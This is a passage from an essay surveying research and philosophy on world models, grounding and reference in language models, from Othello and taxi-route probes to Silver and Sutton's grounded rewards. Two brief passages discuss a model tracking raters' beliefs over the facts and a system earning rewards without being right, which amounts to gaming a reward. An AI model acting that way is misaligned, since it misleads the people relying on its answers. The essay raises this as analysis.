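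The trained network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. While it was writing, probes were used to predict from its activations where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The strongest probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure of the three, and a linear probe scored 63.2%.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the network stored only a list of commands, which the probes learned to carry out. They changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example, and trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the same activations. If the activations held only a list, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. But the score of a medium-strength probe fell from 79.1% to 66.7%, so the activations must have held something about the robot's actual position.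 Still, 66.7% is high, and much of the original score may have come from the probe computing positions from the commands.

Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents states it has not yet reached. Their strongest probe scored 77.3% when predicting the state two commands ahead, barely more than the 75.6% from assuming that nothing will change. It did worse than that assumption when predicting one command ahead.

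The experiment does answer Bender and Koller on one point. The network learned part of what the commands do, although nobody had equipped it to interpret the grids. But the text it learned from contained complete and accurate samples of the robot's world, and a novel or a news report doesn't offer such samples of the world it describes.

### Maps from ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, the names of places and historical figures, among other inputs. They found that linear probes could read approximate locations and dates from the models' activations. The compression argument predicts this result, since a map is a compact way to store many statements about which places are near each other.

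However, a map in a model's activations doesn't show that the places on it exist. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, which Tolkien invented. Text passes on whatever layout its authors had in mind, whether real or invented. A language model's map of Portugal is accurate because surveyors measured Portugal and other writers relied on their work.

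Comparing models trained on different kinds of data partly avoids this problem. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with vision models, which learn from images. As both kinds get larger, they increasingly agree on which items are similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's ideal forms. Photographs record scenes directly rather than what people say about them, so this agreement is some evidence that text carries the structure of the visible world.

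Agreement between language models and vision models is weaker evidence about any particular thing. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured agreement over whole groups of stimuli. The paper measures how much vision models disagree about single images, and uses this to pick out images that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. Many facts also aren't visible, so agreement with a vision model wouldn't show that a language model has the right capital for Australia.

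Other facts are easy to perceive but seldom written down. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings from two large surveys. Some questions were about qualities such as how exciting or pleasant a word is. Others were about how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. For each model and question, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

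| Type of question | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on senses and movement came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had none, but Gemini also had none despite being trained on images. GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the questions most closely related to sight, but the two models differ in many other ways, so training on images may not fully explain the improvements.

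These are old models, and a model can agree with people's ratings without being right about flowers. Still, the order of the results fits the first requirement of Sutskever's argument. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than other features, and a model can't recover from text what hardly affects the text. LeCun's objection about physical skills also rests on how little text records about movement.

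### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The most influential evidence against the view concerns driving directions and comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). In it, Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers had treated legal moves as stronger evidence of a world model than they are. They give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

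They trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from the shortest routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points. A second learned from nearly shortest routes, as if traffic had changed the best way to go. A third learned from random routes. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time.

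Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any directions valid after one are valid after the other, so a network with a coherent map should treat the two alike. The networks often didn't. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with legal ones that it had ranked last. With detours at 10% of moves, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its trips validly. They also drew the map implied by the wandering network's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan lacks. When they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked far more like the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the strange streets.

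For two years this looked like a clear case of good prediction without a world model. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random wandering and found an accurate map. They could read the current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the activations to encode a different intersection, one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials. A separate representation indicated the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

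The network gave such bad directions because it applied a good map to the wrong place. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, where they overlap. In unfamiliar conditions, the signal for the current position gets weaker, and another intersection can drown it out. The 2024 tests created such conditions because the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of routes that they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection.

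They also examined the networks trained on shorter routes, and these results support the original criticism:

| | Shortest routes | Nearly shortest routes | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in training | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips with detours at half of all moves | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Score for treating equivalent routes alike (maximum 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
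| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The first four rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. The networks trained on efficient routes learned compass directions but hardly any of the map. On such routes, a traveller can get most of the way by heading towards the destination, and this shortcut was good enough under the training loss. The amount of training data also differs, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since the second and third networks are the same size and 31 million routes is a lot for 4,580 intersections.

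Othello shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues trained one network on 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 championship games. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-game network treated different move orders alike when they led to the same board, whereas the championship network usually didn't and failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it.

This is a problem for Sutskever's argument because people write with a purpose, much as taxi drivers drive with one. They leave out what readers can take for granted and seldom describe streets that nobody uses. But people on the web describe the same facts for many purposes, which makes web text more like wandering. For example, a timetable, a divorce petition and a parking complaint may all depend on where the same street is. Nobody has measured whether web text is more like taxi driving or wandering.

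The training method matters as well. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues recovered 94.8% of streets from a network trained this way on random wandering, compared with 81.9% from a network of the same size trained only to predict tokens. The extra task would have had less to add if token prediction alone forced a network to learn the whole map.

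### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a single law of gravity that also accounts for falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means an exact match.

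The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using a limited number of correct examples. If the model had already been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searched for the formula behind them found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

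The test was arguably unfair in one respect. A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star, so nobody could work out the mass or the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct forces from each test system, which dealt with much of this problem, and also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formulas were still wrong.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input showed that token 3,500 was next to token 3,501. It had to learn the order of positions from scratch and learned it only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network plain numbers and added some noise during training to make its predictions stable. They could read the dimensions of each planet's ellipse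 from this network's activations almost exactly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). When they limited the network to the last two positions, which is all that Newton's law requires, they could read the force almost exactly (0.999) but the ellipse only approximately (about 0.9).

The same kind of data can therefore lead a network to Kepler's ellipses or to Newton's law, depending on how much of the past it receives. The Keplerian network predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training to predict thus produced a representation of something real, as Sutskever argues it should, but the result was the structure that best fitted the cases at hand rather than the one that explains them. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and only Newton's law would still apply.

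Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They gave boards arbitrary labels, trained networks on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different move orders that lead to the same board got the same label. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 after training on 20 million games and 0.708 without training on any, so the games did not help on this test. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the board itself, the resulting boards often had wrong squares but the right set of legal next moves. The networks seem to have grouped boards by their legal next moves, like a model of the lift that treats floors 2, 3 and 4 as one.

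Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, which has a good map. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations, but a probe can still tell them apart. The grouping makes the network more reliable, because when it confuses two intersections, the move it predicts is usually legal at both. Grouping by next moves is therefore compatible with having a world model, though the labelling test suggests that a network may not use its model when it learns something new.

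### From games to ordinary text

The list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the board, so the text contains everything the network needs. Every transcript is accurate, and the network has nothing else to learn. Beckmann and colleagues therefore leave open what else a network would need in a world that has infinitely many states and does not change in fully predictable ways.

Nobody has a complete list of the facts behind a newspaper report about a strike. The reporter left most of them out, and another paper may contradict the report. This also limits what researchers can test, because training a probe takes thousands of correct answers. They can look for a representation of latitude, but not for one of everything that matters in a strike.

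Tests that use ordinary sentences are rarer, and most involve small worlds. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people could be seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues would be consistent often differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. A model can therefore solve such puzzles and still have an incoherent picture of even a tiny world, though the result may not hold for current models, which are far stronger.

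Othello-GPT shows that token prediction can produce a world model that the network uses. But very good prediction doesn't guarantee one, since the network trained on shortest routes found the best way across Manhattan with hardly any internal map. Researchers don't yet know how much of the world large models represent after training on ordinary text, or how much they rely on shortcuts instead.

To settle that, researchers would need a world whose facts they know but whose documents are as patchy as real ones. They could simulate a town, generate millions of letters, receipts and news reports from what happens there, and keep certain facts out of all of them. They would then train models of increasing size on the documents. Because they wrote the simulation, they could estimate the lowest possible loss and see how close each model came to it.

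If Sutskever is right, the models should get better at questions about the missing facts as the loss falls, including kinds of questions unlike anything in the documents. Changing how a model represents one fact, such as the position of a bridge, should also change every answer that depends on it, from walking directions to which residents will be late for work. If the loss came close to the minimum but the models still got unusual questions wrong, or if moving the bridge changed only the directions, the models would have found a simpler way to predict the text than modeling the town.

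## The view that words are tied to the world by the people who use them

A language model's map of Portugal is a set of numbers. The numbers may match the country's geography, but a crack in a ceiling could match its coastline just as well, and nobody would say the crack is about Portugal. Some philosophers think a word is about something because of the people who use it. Somebody named Lisbon, others learned the name and wrote about the place, and a model trained on their writing uses the name too. If this chain of use is enough, the model's word "Lisbon" refers to the city, even though the model has never had contact with it.

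### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad's 1990 version of the problem involves a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds other strings, then looks those up and finds more. The definitions never connect a word to the thing it refers to, such as a horse or a stone.

Harnad was writing about the AI programs of the time, which handled symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A person could read the symbol HORSE in such a program as meaning horses, but Harnad asked how that meaning could belong to the program itself and not just to the person reading it. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensors. Some internal states would copy the patterns that objects produce on the sensors, others would pick out the features that identify a kind of object, and the symbols would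 get their meaning from both.

A text-only language model has no sensors. It works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a list of numbers seems no more connected to a horse than a string of characters is. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this updated puzzle in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They also think Harnad's solution falls short, because linking a word to a stored image of a horse links one internal item to another, and something still has to make that image represent a horse.

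### Elms, beeches and Peano

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to often depends on facts outside the speaker's head, a position called externalism. One of Putnam's examples is a person who can't tell an elm from a beech and knows nothing that would distinguish them. If this person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false. If the person's word "beech" covered both trees, the statement would be true, so the word must refer only to beeches. Putnam explained this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart, and that people have historically used the word for beeches.

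Putnam also imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before chemistry was known on either planet, people on both could have the same beliefs about the liquid they call "water". Yet the word would refer to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people on each planet have used it for.

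In Kripke's account, somebody gives a thing a name, other people learn the name from that person, and they pass it on. This chain connects each later use to the thing, whatever the speaker believes. Luke, the logic student in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, has only one substantive belief about Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete, but only Gödel did that. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have been talking about Gödel, and his text message would have been true.

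According to externalism, the characters in the dictionary example can refer to horses and stones even if the learner has no idea what they are about, because Chinese speakers have long used them for those things. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point about training text, which consists of words with histories of use. A model's words don't fail to refer just because it has only text, any more than Luke's use of "Peano" fails to refer just because he has read only one sentence about Peano.

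On their account, the question is whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They note, in favour of counting it as a member, that chatbots take part in conversation in ordinary ways. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connected to his brain. He gradually learns to use the screen and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that he means Peano when he writes "Peano".

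Izzy's case is good evidence that a speaker can refer without using the senses to learn about the world. It is weaker evidence that language models can refer, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out. If reference requires wanting or intending something, Izzy meets a requirement that a model might not.

### The argument from missing intentions

Kripke thought that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as the person they got it from used it. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has received the name through the usual chain of speakers, but isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a language model could have even such a minimal intention.

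Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. They also argue that language models lack these intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that Sita has said something false. So her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant, even though everyone around her naturally interpreted it differently.

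Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this beyond ambiguous words, holding that the speaker's intentions also determine which language the speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and in principle any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages. The speaker's intentions are usually implicit, and the speaker may be unable to put them into words.

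They base the second premise on how the models work. Tokens are often fragments with no meaning of their own. The letters "bat" get the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks the data as language. Training also rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

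The point about vectors is true only of the first step in the calculation. The network then adjusts each token's vector, layer by layer, using the text before it, so "bat" soon has different activations after a passage about caves than after one about cricket. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee puts this kind of processing at the centre of an account of reference. Rhee accepts that a word's history connects it to a thing, but argues that history alone can't explain how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas. To do that, the model has to calculate from the context which set of associations is the right one.

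Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, which also makes their second premise less secure than they suggest. Researchers can look for such connections in a network. When researchers changed one disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, its moves changed to match. They could try the same with "bat" by switching a model's internal representation from the animal to the sports equipment. If the rest of the story changed, so that the owner came to collect the bat instead of a wildlife rescuer, the model would have something much like the implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it lacks. But if a model wrote Sita's sentence with nothing before or after it, there might be no internal fact about which bat it was, and their verdict would seem right for that sentence.

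### Models as libraries

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the example of a photocopier to explain how a model's words might refer even if the model has no mind. Suppose a page of a Shakespeare biography comes loose, flies into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The photocopier has no intentions, but the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because it comes from the biographer's use of the name. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's meaning basic and the copy's meaning derivative.

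The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. If it is right, any meaning in a model's output must derive from what people have written. But models write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is often no original to copy.

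To deal with this, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word is a copy and refers to whatever the original did, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would be meaningless, because the words came together by chance. Another program takes existing sentences and swaps the names. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and may never have occurred to anyone. They still judge this sentence meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

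They argue that a large language model preserves the broader property of intelligibility in its training text. Preserving grammar would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Their rough test, which does not consider whether the text is true, is to ask how the output would change if the training text were different. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligibly, but it would presumably write gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

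After defending bibliotechnism, Lederman and Mahowald raise a new problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, had dealings with the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have got its reference from earlier use. In a harder version, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts. They expected models to manage this but did not test it.

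A defender of the library view has to find some person whose intentions tie the new name to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who gave feedback in RLHF.** A model without RLHF could probably do the task too.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's words had meaning.
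- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** This is the option they find most promising, but a reader can make equally good sense of words that the wind has written in sand.

They think it is simpler to say that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. So anyone who finds this theory at all plausible should treat invented names as some evidence that models have intentions.

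The evidence seems slight because it has another simple explanation. Writers have long given people false names and let a description identify them, and the training text contains many examples. The words "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" inherit their reference in the ordinary way, and "Marion Starlight" may refer to whoever fits the description.

The two explanations give different results if the model makes a mistake. Suppose it had added that Starlight was born in Paris. Robespierre was born in Arras, so if the name refers to whoever fits the whole description, it now refers to nobody. If the model had already settled on Robespierre, it has made a false statement about him. Researchers could test for this by looking for a representation of Robespierre in the activations while the model writes the name, replacing it with one of Danton, and seeing whether the later facts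 change. They might find no representation of Robespierre, because a model can write a good riddle without choosing the answer in advance, as long as each new line fits the ones before it.

### Information with a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the states inside the network first. If those states are about things in the world, they argue, the sentences that they help to produce can be meaningful too. For the word "dog", their five kinds of grounding come to this:

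- **Referential:** the word is connected to dogs.
- **Sensorimotor:** it is connected to stored images, sounds or movements.
- **Relational:** it is connected to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative:** two speakers work out that they mean the same thing by it.
- **Epistemic:** it is connected to a store of facts about dogs.

Only referential grounding connects a word to anything outside language and the mind. The other kinds link it to further words, images or facts, which would need a connection of their own. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that only referential grounding matters here, but denies that anyone has shown that language models achieve it.

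Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for it from the mainstream philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Text can supply this information because the people who wrote it had dealt with the world. The connection is indirect, but people can talk about things they know only indirectly, as most people do with enriched uranium.

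Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent anything. Functions of this kind come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. In the same way, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

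In a language model, training selects the internal states. Pretraining selects them for helping to predict tokens, which seems to give them functions that concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière have two replies. The first is that later training can give states functions that concern the world. If judges compare pairs of answers purely for truthfulness, and training makes the better answers more probable, it strengthens the states that help to produce true answers. It strengthens them because they carry information about the facts, so they acquire the function of carrying it. The second, more tentative reply is that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, for example, developed an internal board because tracking the discs helped to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow rules as strict as a game's.

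On this account, whether a network's states refer to anything depends on its history, so only one of two identical networks might refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained chatbot. It would answer every question as the chatbot does, but on their account none of its internal states would be about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A network that receives pixels from a camera might still have internal states that are only about patterns of pixels. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that newer robots are a more interesting case. Their training combines images, language and movement, and strengthens at least some internal states because those states help the robot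 act successfully.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that they are explaining where meaning comes from, not ability. That seems fair, since plenty of simple animals have internal states that represent things without having impressive abilities.

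A bigger problem with their first reply is that judges reward the answers they believe to be true. An internal state that tracked the judges' beliefs would earn the same reward as one that tracked the facts wherever the judges were right, and a higher reward wherever they were wrong. So it is unclear whether training gives the state the function of tracking the facts or the judges' opinions. These two descriptions lead to different predictions about what the model will say when the judges are mistaken. The uncertainty therefore matters even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that general worries about pinning down exactly what a state represents are misguided in a scientific theory.

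### Starting from what chatbots do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that there is no symbol grounding problem, and they reject the demand to explain grounding before attributing understanding to a model. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France. They then argue that a system that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, desires and intentions, so ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

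As part of their case, Cappelen and Dever attack two common arguments against machine understanding. The first is that a language model is "just" autocomplete. They reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is just dyed cotton and linen and has no value. The second is that a model's strange mistakes prove it has no mind. They reply that children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that children have no thoughts.

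Both replies are sound, but they only remove reasons for doubt. The positive case depends on the opening observation, which the sceptics dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would agree that ChatGPT prints "Paris" but deny that anyone has observed it understanding the question. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending such observations, and they can point out that we usually credit other people with understanding on similar evidence. But we also know that other people have bodies and brains like ours, and it is hard to say how much of our confidence that they understand comes from that.

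### Content that people have already grounded

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé agree that the meaning in a model's output comes from people, but conclude that the model has no grounding of its own. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the first, a person reads and interprets books and websites. On the second, the person writes a prompt, and a model trained on the same sort of content produces tokens, which the person interprets. People also have direct experience of the world, and the model doesn't. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé therefore say that the model "circumvents" the symbol grounding problem.

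They define success for the second route by comparing it with the first. Let h be a person's situation, including what they already know and what they want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could get from reliable content in that situation. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader would get from the model's answer. The answer is sound if every claim in it is also one that the careful person could have reached:

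P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

If someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. An answer that lists only light and carbon dioxide is sound but incomplete. A refusal to answer also counts as sound, because its set of claims is empty. A claim outside the human set is a hallucination.

They also define a stricter condition for ambiguous prompts. Suppose two people type "How long is the flight to Birmingham?", one going to England and the other to Alabama. The model receives the same words from both. To be safe, it may state only what belongs to both people's sets, which probably rules out giving a number of hours.

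The human set can include false claims, because the sources may be wrong. For about three decades before 1956, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46. A model trained on those books would have been sound if it answered 48 and hallucinating if it answered 46, even though 46 is right. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé accept this kind of result because they define a hallucination as an unsupported claim, not a false one. Their condition therefore measures the model against the written record. In their analysis, direct experience is the one thing that people have and models lack, but it plays no part in the definition of soundness.

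It is also doubtful that "circumvents" describes only machines. Someone who has only read about enriched uranium relies on content that others have grounded, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that this explains how the person's words came to be about uranium without casting doubt on whether they are. The reader could visit an enrichment plant and correct a mistaken belief they got from a book, but their word "uranium" already referred to uranium before the visit.

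### Why reference doesn't bring accuracy

Luke's text message could be false only because "Peano" referred to Peano. So if an argument shows that a model's words refer, it applies to the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and gives no reason to trust either. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about their own account, which allows a model that sometimes hallucinates to have internal states that are about the world.

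Accuracy doesn't depend on reference either. The untrained network with the lucky weights would do as well on any exam as the chatbot it matches, though its states wouldn't be about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think all chatbot output is meaningless, accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from it.

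## The view that the tie depends on correction by the world

Suppose a model's word "lead" refers to lead, and its weights represent well how much lead tap water usually contains. The model can still give the wrong figure for a particular kitchen, and neither fact will help anyone find the mistake. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that debates about reference leave this problem largely unresolved, and turns to assertion, commitment and accountability instead. Defenders of the fourth view look for a mechanism by which a conflict between an answer and the facts can change the answer.

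Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argued that an AI system can create and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He was mainly criticizing large hand-built databases with entries such as "Birds have wings", which only a person could check. Early chess programs had a similar weakness. They relied on programmers' rules about which moves suited which positions, but the rules interfered with one another, and the programs lost to others that searched ahead to see where each move led. A system may also be able to correct one part of its knowledge and not another. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could verify its choice of moves but not the formula it used to score positions, which people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did improve its own scoring.

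### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) turned this idea into a programme for current AI. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In RLHF, a person usually decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. A grounded reward measures what happens afterwards, and it can still come from a person. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was dry supplies a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits an agent, because the agent can't discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

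The agents they have in mind would also have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate short conversations, and would use sensors and instruments as well as text. For example, a health assistant might use a world model to predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would change after it recommended a gym. The user's watch would record the actual change, and the assistant would use the difference to correct its world model. Sutton told Patel that language models lack this kind of prediction.

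Somebody still has to choose what counts as success. Silver and Sutton suggest that the user state a goal such as "improve my fitness", that a separate network turn it into a mix of measurements, and that the user's reported satisfaction adjust the mix over time. They grant that this doesn't guarantee a perfect match with what people want. A system can also earn a reward that comes from the world without being right about the world, just as a student can raise an exam mark without learning much Spanish.

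Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Without this loop of experiment and revision, they write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

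This view is about half right, because written records also preserve unexplained mismatches between theory and observation. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, using published figures and no new experiment. A system with only a library could in principle have done the same. But it couldn't have checked whether starlight bends around the sun by the amount the theory predicts, which required photographs of an eclipse in 1919.

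Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the programme. The company, which investors value at $5 billion, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

### Imitation as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel argues that imitation can supply the first attempts an agent needs in order to learn from consequences. Patel accepts that pretraining teaches a model what a person was likely to say, which isn't ground truth, but thinks it more useful to ask whether imitation helps the model learn from ground truth later. After reinforcement learning, models have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and written whole applications, and Patel argues that they couldn't have done so without starting from human text.

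Arithmetic supports Patel's argument. A model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward until one of its attempts passes. If the right answer is one particular string of 20 tokens, and an untrained model picks each token at random from 100,000, it succeeds on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If pretraining raises the chance to one in a thousand, a developer who runs 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes to reinforce. Even then, the model learns slowly, because an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long, while its pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. At a success rate of 1%, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average. Patel makes the same complaint and notes that animals learn far more from what they observe along the way.

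Patel also compares AlphaGo, a Go program that started from human games, with AlphaZero, which started from nothing. AlphaZero became the stronger player, so the human games were unnecessary, but they didn't stop AlphaGo from also becoming better than any human. However, starting from nothing is easier in Go than it would be elsewhere. When a program plays against itself, one side always wins, so even random play earns a reward in the first game, whereas random text almost never proves a theorem. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's leading example, fits Patel's argument better than theirs, because it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more.

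Patel goes too far in describing imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses a token and earns a reward for accuracy. In pretraining, the corpus supplies the right token after every guess, whereas a reinforcement learner finds out only how well its own choice did. The model's guess also has no effect on what comes next, as Sutton had pointed out.

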